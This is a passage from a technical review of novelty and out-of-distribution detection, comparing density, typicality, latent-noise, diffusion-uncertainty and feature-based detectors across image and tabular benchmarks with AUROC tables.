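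It first passes every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and stores the resulting features. For a new image x, it finds the highest cosine similarity c(x) between its features and any stored ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. It then adds random noise to every pixel value,

x′ = x + noise, with standard deviation α · (1 − c(x)),

and uses the flow's log density at x′ as the score. With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 of the 256 brightness levels. An image with a similarity of 0.6 gets four times as much. The noise raises the entropy of novel images more than that of familiar ones, which removes the advantage that simple novel images had.

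They tested this on ten pairs with ResFlow and compared it with two simpler versions. The first discards the image and gives the flow only noise, with the similarity setting the noise's strength. The second uses the similarity as the score, without a density model. The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs.

| Familiar against novel | Plain log density | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
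|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

On the other six pairs, all three versions scored above 0.998.

These are the best results in this group of methods, but the density model contributes little to them. In the noise-only version, the flow isn't given the image and mainly measures the strength of the noise, which depends only on the similarity. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their method doesn't outperform similarity alone. They interpret the noise-only result as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends more on entropy than on an image's content.

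One experiment, meant to show that the density can add something, replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images than for novel ones. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, these numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.759, and the full method reached 0.816. But density alone scores 0.997 on that pair, so combining it with an unreliable similarity can lose most of the information it provided.

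### What each guess misses

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) tested the background ratio and the compressor score on a wider range of novel images. The table gives both scores' AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Novel images | Background ratio | PNG | JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.479 | 0.882 | 0.969 |
| CelebA | 0.732 | 0.697 | 0.381 |
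| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| One constant colour | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The background ratio misses nearly all digits and single-colour images, perhaps because the two models don't fit the background equally well. A model trained on speckled pictures gives a perfectly smooth picture a lower density than a model trained on clean pictures does, so smooth pictures can still get a high ratio. Using a variational autoencoder, Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.050 for the ratio on SVHN, whereas Ren and colleagues obtained 0.931 with PixelCNN++. Choi and colleagues were promoting a rival score and may have tuned the ratio less carefully, but they also report that the amount of speckling needs delicate tuning.

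The compressor score has the opposite weakness. It works very well on images simpler than the familiar ones, but complicated images make larger files, so the score subtracts more from them and they look less novel. With the variational autoencoder, the PNG version had an AUROC of 0.172 on random noise, compared with 1.000 for plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon found the same reversal when they modelled MNIST and used clothing as the novel images. Plain density had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.341 for a complexity-based score and 0.087 for a likelihood ratio.

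A background model also provides no correction for properties that its alterations leave unchanged. Choi and colleagues tested this by making CelebA's faces darker or brighter, with a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. They compared Ren's random pixel changes with blurring:

| Brightness of the faces | Random pixel changes | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of normal | 0.010 | 0.941 |
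| Normal | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| 1.8 times normal | 0.870 | 0.004 |

Every row uses the same faces, but changing their brightness turns a nearly useless detector into a good one, or the reverse. Neither kind of damage changes an image's overall brightness much, so the background model doesn't learn how novel images might differ in brightness.

Using a general image model as the reference avoids many of these failures, but it works poorly when familiar and novel images are both ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the reference should fit both well. The score then has to rely on p_in to distinguish one collection of everyday objects from another, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was only 0.528.

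Kim and Yoon's noise depends on whether a classifier's features differ between familiar and novel images. In a test with 15 kinds of corrupted MNIST digits, their method matched or beat similarity alone on corruptions that substantially changed the images' entropy. Similarity alone did better on geometric changes, which change the entropy little.

### Choosing the settings without novel examples

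Familiar data alone don't determine the best mutation rate for a background model. If the rate is too low, the two models are nearly identical and their ratio contains little information. If it is too high, the background model learns nothing useful.

For their main results, Ren and colleagues chose the rate by testing candidates on novel data not used in the final test. They used NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, for the FashionMNIST model, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. This keeps the test images out of the tuning, but the tuning still uses novel examples.

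They also tried choosing the settings without any novel data. They randomly changed 2% of the pixels in familiar images and treated the results as novel. For FashionMNIST, both approaches gave the same weight penalty but different mutation rates. The table gives the AUROC of each choice on three kinds of novel image.

| Settings chosen with | Mutation rate | Simulated novel images | NotMNIST | MNIST |
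|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST | 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.798 | 0.996 |
| Simulated novel images | 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.414 | 0.958 |

Ren and colleagues cite the 0.958 on MNIST as evidence that the settings are easy to tune. But the same settings do worse than guessing on NotMNIST, and a user with only familiar data would see just the 0.989 from the simulation. The simulation tests whether the ratio can detect speckled clothing, which may be a poor predictor of whether it can detect letters.

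The simulation worked better for bacteria, where the difference between novel and familiar inputs could be estimated from biology. Bacteria in the same genus share about 96.4% of their sequence on average, and those in the same family about 90.1%, so Ren and colleagues mutated 10% of the letters. Tuning on these simulated inputs selected the same mutation rate and weight penalty as tuning on the real bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2015.

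Kim and Yoon used α = 0.4 for all ten pairs and 0.1 for the noise-only version. They suggest adjusting α if the user expects novel inputs to have higher or lower entropy than familiar ones.

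## Scores that test typicality, local geometry or latent noise

Every ratio score depends on a guess about what novel inputs look like. Several groups have tried to avoid this guess by keeping the trained model and checking another property of the input. They test whether its density is unusually high or low, how many directions the model lets it vary in, whether a flow maps it to realistic noise, or how uncertain a diffusion model is when denoising it. Most of these scores detect images of house numbers far better than plain density does. Zhang and colleagues proved that none of them can work against every novel source. Some of the best results also come from testing inputs in batches or from settings that researchers chose using novel examples.

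### Comparing a batch's average with the entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues argued in 2019 that familiar inputs should have a log density close to its average, so an unusually high density is as suspicious as an unusually low one. Their typicality test takes a batch of M inputs and calculates

ε = | −(1/M) · [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_M)] − H |,

where H is the model's entropy. It flags the whole batch if ε exceeds a threshold.

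There is no formula for the entropy of a deep generative model. In theory, one can estimate it by averaging −log p over images that the model generates, but Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by averaging over the training images. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25 letters from NotMNIST, the test based on generated images flagged none of the batches, while the test based on training images flagged all of them. The two averages would agree if the model were perfect. Because they differ, the test that works compares a batch with the training data rather than with the model's typical set.

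They set the threshold with a bootstrap, which resamples a dataset to see how much a statistic varies by chance. They drew 50 batches of size M with replacement from 5,000 held-out familiar images, calculated ε for each and used the 99th percentile as the threshold. With only 50 batches, this is close to the largest value, so 1% is only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. On other familiar images, the rate was between 0% and 5%. The table gives the share of novel batches that the test flagged.

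| Model and training data | Novel images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
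| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces chance variation. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution and novel scores have the same spread but a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test catches 14% of single novel inputs, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten. An ordinary t-test on the average log density did almost as well as the typicality test in most of the experiments, which suggests averaging matters more than the theory of typical sets.

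The gain disappears if novel inputs are mixed with familiar ones. In the same example, a batch of one novel input and nine familiar ones would be flagged only about 2% of the time.

Larger batches don't help the typicality test if the novel source has the same average log density as the familiar one, which is why the PixelCNN results for NotMNIST never improve. With the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average score of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new CelebA images, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR images and passed the faces. A test that compares whole distributions of scores, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can do better. With the ImageNet model, it flagged 89% of batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, while the typicality test flagged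 74%.

For a single image, the typicality test uses two thresholds on the log density, one low and one high. It works poorly when the scores of familiar images are widely spread, as they are for photographs. Bomatter and colleagues tested it with a continuous normalizing flow, which moves an image to noise along a smooth path. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.105 for plain density. But most of the images with the highest novelty scores were simple CIFAR-10 pictures, often with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contained both the highest-density and the lowest-density images in the comparison, so a detector that flags both extremes will flag familiar images first.

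### Why the typical set and not another one?

A region that holds 95% of familiar inputs gives a 5% false alarm rate, and there are endlessly many such regions. Zhang and colleagues object that preferring the typical set over similar sets is arbitrary. In the standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, each of these regions holds about 95% of the probability:

- the shell between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre
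- the ball within 56.6 of the centre
- everything more than 54.3 from the centre
- every point whose first coordinate is below 1.645.

All four reject the same share of familiar inputs, so familiar data give no reason to prefer one. They differ in which novel inputs they reject. The ball is best when novel inputs are spread uniformly, because it has the smallest volume. The shell is far better when they cluster near the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the typical set is not the smallest high-probability set, but note that its size is of the same order.

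Wang and colleagues, who proposed an outlier test in 2020, also argued that a detector should check whether an input falls in the typical set instead of relying only on its likelihood. Zhang and colleagues quote this argument but reject its premise that images of house numbers could have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, since they think that distribution never produces such images.

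Another explanation of why typicality tests work is that they correct for errors in the model. If a model trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly gives house numbers a very high density, an upper threshold will catch them, whatever the reason for the error. Detection rates alone can't show which explanation is right, since both predict that an upper threshold helps with today's models. The explanations differ in what they predict for a perfect model. The upper threshold would still be necessary if house numbers really do have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, but it would only cause false alarms if that density is an error.

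### Several statistics, or several models

A flow's score for an image is the sum of a latent density term and a volume term, so unusual values of the two can cancel out. If the latent term is 100 nats below average and the volume term is 100 nats above, the image has an average score. Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks several statistics separately to catch such cases. Bomatter and colleagues describe the version for flows, which uses the latent term, the volume term and their sum. It fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to the training images' values of each statistic. For a new image, it adds the log-densities of the three values under these estimates and flags the image if the total is low.

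Each kernel estimate can have any shape, so an unusual value makes an image score as more novel whether the value is high or low. But the method adds the three results as if the statistics were independent, although the third is the sum of the other two. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, its AUROC of 0.802 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only slightly better than typicality's. It also shared some of typicality's errors and ranked many simple CIFAR-10 images among the most novel.

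The ensemble criterion of Choi and Jang (2018) uses several models instead of several statistics. Known as WAIC, it trains a number of models from different random starting points and scores an input by

average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

where both are taken across the models. A low score means that the input is novel. The variance should lower the scores of novel inputs if the models disagree about them more than about familiar ones.

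Attempts to reproduce the result have conflicted. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that the scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10. They then changed the optimiser and added early stopping, the two differences from the original that they had identified, but this made no difference. Bomatter and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.332 with five continuous flows, which disagreed about equally on both datasets. They suggest that these flows give more stable likelihoods than Glow does, but this can't explain why Nalisnick and colleagues failed, since they used Glow. However, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained an AUROC of 0.760 with five Glow models in *EigenScore*.

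The formula subtracts a variance from an average, so its ranking depends on the units. If five models differ by about 50 nats on an image, the variance is about 2,500, enough to outweigh big differences in the average. Dividing every log density by 3,072 to get a value per dimension reduces the variance to about 0.0003, which has almost no effect. The disagreement score of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato avoids this problem because it uses the models' relative likelihoods for a single input.

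Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues proposed for VAEs in 2020, refits the model to each test input. If θ stands for the original parameters and θₓ for the parameters after further training on x alone, the score is

log p(x; θₓ) − log p(x; θ).

This method scores an image by how much its likelihood rises when the model is fitted to it. A familiar image's likelihood should rise little, because the model has already learned to represent images like it, and a novel image's should rise more. A simple image has a high likelihood both before and after fitting, so the effect of its simplicity should largely cancel, as it does in a ratio score. Because the reference model is fitted to the test input, the method needs no samples of novel data or guesses about what they look like, but it must run a new optimisation for every input.

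### Requiring both density and dimension

Kamkari and colleagues accept a high density only when the local intrinsic dimension is also high, rather than setting an upper limit on density. This excludes regions like the needle in their earlier example, which is very dense but extends in only one direction. Their detector flags an input if its log density is below one threshold or its estimated dimension is below another.

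The main difficulty is estimating the dimension around a novel input. Standard methods count the directions in which nearby data points spread, but there are no familiar data near a novel input, and the model almost never generates samples there. Kamkari and colleagues get the estimate from the trained model itself.

For a flow, the estimate uses the Jacobian of the map from noise to images. This map turns a tiny ball of latent points into an ellipsoid around the image, and the Jacobian's singular values measure how much the ball is stretched or squeezed along each axis. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ. A flow that produced the disc would have singular values of about 1, 1 and 10⁻⁷, so the estimate would be 2. For the needle, they would be about 1, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, so the estimate would be 1. Because a flow is invertible, none of its singular values is exactly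 zero, so the estimate depends on treating very small ones as zero.

For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. If the image lies on a surface, these directions point back towards the surface at right angles to it. Around a line in three dimensions, for example, they span two dimensions, which leaves one along the line. The surface's estimated dimension is the total number of dimensions minus the number that the directions span, again after discarding small singular values.

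No single τ worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues set it for each one using only familiar data. They estimated the dimension around training images from their nearest neighbours, then chose the τ that gave matching results. They acknowledge that their diffusion estimates differ greatly from those of established methods on images, but argue that detection only requires the estimates to rank images correctly.

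| Familiar against novel | Spline flow, density only | Spline flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST against Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
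| MNIST against Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These AUROCs are more generous than those of a detector with one threshold. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues use whichever pair detects the largest share of novel inputs at each rate. One option is to set the dimension threshold so low that it never flags anything, which leaves the plain density rule. The combined AUROC therefore can't fall below the AUROC for density alone, which is partly why the last row shows no loss. A user without novel examples would have to divide the permitted false alarms between the two thresholds in advance, and might choose badly.

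The improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is still too large to come only from choosing thresholds freely, because the dimension estimate has to separate many of the house numbers from the photographs to produce it. The steepness of the log density at an image, a simpler measure of local geometry, was much less consistent. Its AUROC was 0.722 on this pair with the same spline flow, but only 0.200 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.080 on SVHN against CelebA.

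### Checking whether the latent values look like noise

A continuous normalizing flow should map familiar images to latent values that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. Bomatter and colleagues treat them as a sample large enough for a statistical test, so they can test a single image without a batch.

Testing only the latent point's distance from the centre is not enough. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this on a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, adapting an idea from Choi and Jang. The test flagged 96% of pairs of NotMNIST letters but no batches of MNIST digits, even with 25 digits in each. A latent point can lie at the expected distance from the centre and still contain visible edges, such as the ones Kirichenko and colleagues found when they displayed latent values as images.

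The test by Bomatter and colleagues, which they call Signal in the Noise, therefore combines two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution. With the d values sorted from z₁, the smallest, to z_d, the largest, it is

A = −d − Σ [(2i − 1)/d] · [ln Φ(z_i) + ln(1 − Φ(z_(d+1−i)))],

where the sum runs over i from 1 to d and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. A wrong average, spread or shape makes A large.

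The other statistic tests for patterns among the latent values. It breaks the values into waves of different frequencies, measures the strength of each wave and divides the standard deviation of the strengths by their average. This ratio should be close to 1 for pure noise. A repeating pattern such as a checkerboard concentrates the strength in a few frequencies and raises the ratio well above 1.

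Halving every latent value changes A but not the wave statistic. Shuffling the values changes only the wave statistic. Bomatter and colleagues combine the two by converting each to the share of held-out familiar images with a lower or equal value, then using the larger share as the novelty score.

The method can detect novel data that plain density ranks as more familiar. In the earlier example with normal distributions, novel data had half the spread of familiar data, so a novel input's latent values would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 1. With 3,072 values, A would detect this almost every time.

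The table compares AUROCs for single images. The ensemble used five continuous flows, and the other scores used one.

| Familiar against novel | Log density | Typicality | Density of states | Ensemble | Latent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
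| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The latent-noise test was the best or nearly the best on every pair, including those on which plain density already worked. Its weakest result was on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways, such as blurring them or adding fog. The latent-noise test had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for log density. Its AUROC was 0.97 for JPEG compression but only 0.60 for changes in contrast.

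Large areas of constant colour remain visible in the latent values, even when the image is a familiar one from CIFAR-10. A perfect flow would turn these images into ordinary noise too, so the test partly detects a defect in the network. Bomatter and colleagues think the defect probably comes from the network's UNet architecture.

They also say that the test provides strict control of the false alarm rate. They split n held-out familiar images into halves, use one half to convert the two statistics into shares and the other to set the threshold. For a target rate α, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than

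α + 4√[ln(4/δ)/n] + √[ln(2/δ)/n].

With 5,000 images held out from CIFAR-10's training set and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to 0.146. A target rate of 5% therefore guarantees only that the rate is at most 19.6%, and lowering that limit to 6% would take about a million held-out images. The bound is very cautious, and the measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the target.

The control comes from the held-out images rather than from the use of latent noise, so any fixed score, including plain density, can have it.

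### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model can score novelty without a likelihood. Graham and colleagues (2023) add noise to an image and let the model remove it. Liu and colleagues (2023) hide part of the image and let the model fill it in. Both groups then measure how much the result differs from the original. Heng and colleagues (2024) instead measure how quickly the path between an image and noise changes and how sharply it bends.

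Shoushtari and colleagues instead measure the model's uncertainty when it removes noise. Suppose that xₜ is an image x plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Many clean images could have produced xₜ, and the best denoiser D returns their average. How widely these clean images vary around the average is given by their covariance matrix, which one can calculate from the denoiser:

Cov(x | xₜ) = σ² · J_D(xₜ),

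where J_D is the Jacobian of D. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the directions of greatest uncertainty. The idea is that a model trained on familiar images will be more uncertain about novel ones.

Calculating the full matrix would be slow, so EigenScore finds only its leading directions, using repeated small steps. It nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards along a direction v, runs the denoiser on both versions and uses the difference between the outputs as the next direction. Repeating this turns v towards a direction of high uncertainty. At each of several noise levels, EigenScore adds up the three largest eigenvalues, averages the sum over 20 random draws of noise and standardises the result using the training images. The novelty score is the sum of these results over all levels.

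To justify it, Shoushtari and colleagues prove that a denoiser built for familiar data makes larger errors on novel data than one built for the novel data. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the first denoiser must make larger errors on novel inputs than on familiar ones. The theorem compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to both familiar and novel data.

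Familiar data with a standard normal distribution provide a counterexample. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best denoiser for these data halves its input and has a mean squared error of 0.50. On novel data with half the standard deviation, its error is 0.31, which is smaller than its error on familiar data. The theorem still holds, because a denoiser built for the novel data would have an error of 0.20. The variance from the formula is 0.5 for every input, so EigenScore couldn't distinguish the two sources. Evidence that it works on images therefore has to come from experiments.

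In the table, "tuned" means Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pair, using 500 familiar and 500 novel images that were not in the test. "Fixed" means they used the same settings for every pair.

| Familiar against novel | Reconstruction (Graham) | Filling in (Liu) | Path shape (Heng) | EigenScore, tuned | EigenScore, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
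| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.825 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.652 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.869 | 0.834 |

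EigenScore's clearest success is on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, two datasets of similar photographs that most other scores barely separate. This result hardly depends on tuning. But the AUROC drops to about 0.64 when the datasets are swapped, so the method doesn't reliably separate similar datasets.

Tuning accounts for much of its lead in the averages. With fixed settings, its advantage over reconstruction shrinks from 0.052 to 0.017, and it does worse than guessing at detecting CelebA images with the CIFAR-100 model. To detect CelebA, the tuned version used only a low noise level with the CIFAR-10 model but two much higher ones with the CIFAR-100 model. Someone without examples of the novel images would have no obvious way to choose these levels.

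Image preparation can matter more than the settings. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which Heng and colleagues used their score to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match CelebA, and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead. Enlarging small images blurs them, so the score had been detecting blur.

### Access and computation

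Some of these scores work with any model that gives a likelihood, while others need access to the model's internal calculations or many extra runs of the network.

| Score | What it needs | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Log densities of training and held-out images, and preferably a batch of inputs from one source | One density calculation |
| Density of states | The separate terms of the density | One density calculation |
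| Ensemble criterion | Several trained models, usually five | One density calculation per model |
| Likelihood regret | Permission to change the model's parameters | A short training run |
| Two thresholds | Derivatives of a flow, or the denoiser of a diffusion model | A full Jacobian, or thousands of denoiser runs |
| Latent noise | A continuous flow and held-out familiar images | One pass from image to noise |
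| EigenScore | The denoiser of a diffusion model | Hundreds of denoiser runs or more |

The two-threshold detector needs the most computation for large images. Its diffusion version uses more noisy copies than the image has values, so a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, needs more than 3,072 denoiser runs. For flows, Bomatter and colleagues consider the full Jacobian manageable with Glow but too computationally demanding with modern continuous flows. EigenScore, with five noise levels, 20 draws and three directions, takes 600 denoiser runs each time it updates the directions.

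The latent-noise test takes much less computation than calculating a density. It doesn't need the volume term, which a continuous flow has to accumulate along the whole path, and sorting 3,072 numbers and finding their wave strengths takes almost no time compared with running the network. On the hardware that Bomatter and colleagues used, calculating densities took about six minutes per 1,000 images.

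## Results on sensor data, learned features, text and other signals

Density thresholds work better on some kinds of data than on raw pixels. Gaussian mixtures are good at finding outliers in tables of measurements, and densities fitted to a network's features can separate image datasets that pixel densities can't. But models of speech and brain activity, like models of images, give some novel inputs a higher density than familiar ones.

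### Monitoring pipelines and engines

Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* used the novelty of inputs to judge when to trust a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines also carrying other fluids, such as water or gas. In Bishop's view, a major obstacle to using networks in industry was the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. The study therefore examined how the reliability of the network's outputs varied with the novelty of its inputs. Detection rates alone don't measure this relationship, because a network may handle some novel inputs well and some familiar ones badly.

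Data is also scarce in jet-engine monitoring, which makes overfitting more likely. Engineers can measure overfitting with cross-validation, fitting the model to most of the recordings, scoring the rest, and repeating until every recording has been held out. The share of held-out recordings that the model accepts as normal estimates the share of unseen normal recordings it would accept in use.

### Density against its rivals on tables of data

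The main rivals on tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements, are nearest-neighbour methods and isolation forests. The basic nearest-neighbour score is the distance r from an input to its k-th closest training input. This is a density threshold in another form. A ball of radius r around the input holds k of the n training inputs, so in d dimensions the density there is roughly

k / (n · c · r^d),

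where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking inputs by r therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this estimate. An isolation forest works differently. It splits the data at random values of randomly chosen columns and counts how many splits it takes to separate an input from the rest. Outliers usually need few.

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 methods that use no labels on 57 datasets and found none statistically better than the others. To find out when each method works, the researchers also fitted models to the normal data and generated anomalies of known kinds. For global anomalies, they drew points uniformly from a box slightly larger than the range of the data. Nearest-neighbour distance detected these best, as Bishop's argument suggests.

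Local anomalies were drawn from the same clusters as the normal data, but with each cluster's covariance multiplied by five. The local outlier factor (LOF) detected these best. A single density threshold has trouble when clusters differ in width. Suppose half the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half, far away, have a standard deviation of 10. In one dimension, a point three standard deviations from the centre of the tight cluster still has a higher density than the centre of the loose one. LOF corrects for this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, but it did poorly on anomalies that form clusters of their own.

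Anomalies in the training data cause a similar problem. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times in both the training and test sets, the median AUROC of the methods that don't use labels fell by about 16%. Repeated anomalies form dense clumps, so a density model can score them as normal.

Two newer comparisons rank the competing methods very differently. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested 17 methods on 47 of the ADBench datasets, and *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets. The table gives the mean AUROC from *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* and the average rank from *MacrOData*, where 1 is best. A dash means the comparison didn't include that method.

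| Method | Mean AUROC, 47 datasets | Average rank, 2,446 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.708 | – |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | – | 4.88 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 6.20 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.729 | 6.68 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.730 | 8.15 |
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 9.56 |

The kernel estimate had a low average but came first on six of the 47 datasets, slightly more than the isolation forest did. A much cruder density model, which makes a separate histogram for each column and ignores dependence between columns, averaged 0.743. These datasets have up to 1,555 columns, so avoiding estimating a joint density may help more than modelling the dependence.

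The isolation forest ranks first in the table on the smaller collection and last on the larger one. This may be partly because Han and colleagues leave anomalies in the training set, whereas Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues train only on normal inputs, which suits density estimation. The anomalies also differ. The larger collection includes 790 datasets with real faults, frauds and similar events, and another 856 made from classification datasets by treating the largest class as normal. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues argue that the anomalies in ADBench mostly resemble Gaussian noise added to every column. As evidence, they show that a diffusion-based method that performed best on ADBench ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours.

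The larger comparison is also biased in favour of Gaussian mixtures. Its other 800 datasets are synthetic, and for some of them the researchers drew the data from a Gaussian mixture and labelled points with low likelihood under it as outliers. Thresholding a Gaussian mixture is therefore close to the rule that produced those labels. Density estimation still did well overall, and only OutFormer, a network pretrained to find outliers in tables it has never encountered, had a better average rank, at 4.84.

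### Densities fitted to learned features

Before a classifier chooses a label, it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Fitting a density to these features instead of the pixels usually reduces the number of dimensions and removes much of the fine texture that dominates pixel densities. One common method gives each class c a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all the classes. For an input with features f, the novelty score is the smallest value over the classes of

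(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far f is from a class's mean relative to the normal spread in that direction. The log density of f under class c is a constant minus half this distance, so the method thresholds the density under the closest class.

In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a Gaussian mixture, without class labels, to features from classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The features of misclassified test images tended to have low density. A PixelCNN fitted to the pixels gave correctly and wrongly classified images almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The mixture also predicted mistakes better than a VAE or a flow fitted to the same features, so a more flexible density model isn't always a better detector. The mixture also detected adversarial images, which are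 altered slightly to fool the classifier, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 1.00 depending on the attack and the classifier.

However, a misclassified CIFAR-100 image is not novel, because it comes from the same source as the training data. Flagging it helps prevent mistakes but counts as a false alarm in novelty detection. Kirichenko and colleagues, and later Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, did test feature densities on novel datasets, with good results.

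### Do these detectors measure novelty at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that no detector based on a classifier's outputs or features tests whether an input comes from a different source. Some detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, but it can be unsure about an ambiguous familiar image and confident about a novel one. This objection doesn't apply to density models, because they don't use label probabilities.

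Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. They can miss novel inputs because a classifier learns only features that help separate its own classes. One paper describes a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that does not require learning what separates cats from dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A density on those features has the same limitation, because it must give two inputs with identical features the same score.

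To find out how much of the error comes from overlap between familiar and novel features, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two, using examples of both, for each of four networks trained on ImageNet. On the harder novel datasets, even these classifiers couldn't separate them cleanly. The researchers treat the remaining error as a limit on all feature-based methods. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

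Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and novel inputs, irrelevant features can hide it. Suppose that a network produces 512 independent features, each standard normal for familiar inputs, and that novel inputs differ only in one feature, whose mean is 5. A detector using that feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 512 features, so the shift adds an average of 25 to a total whose standard deviation is about 32 for familiar inputs, and the AUROC falls to about 0.7.

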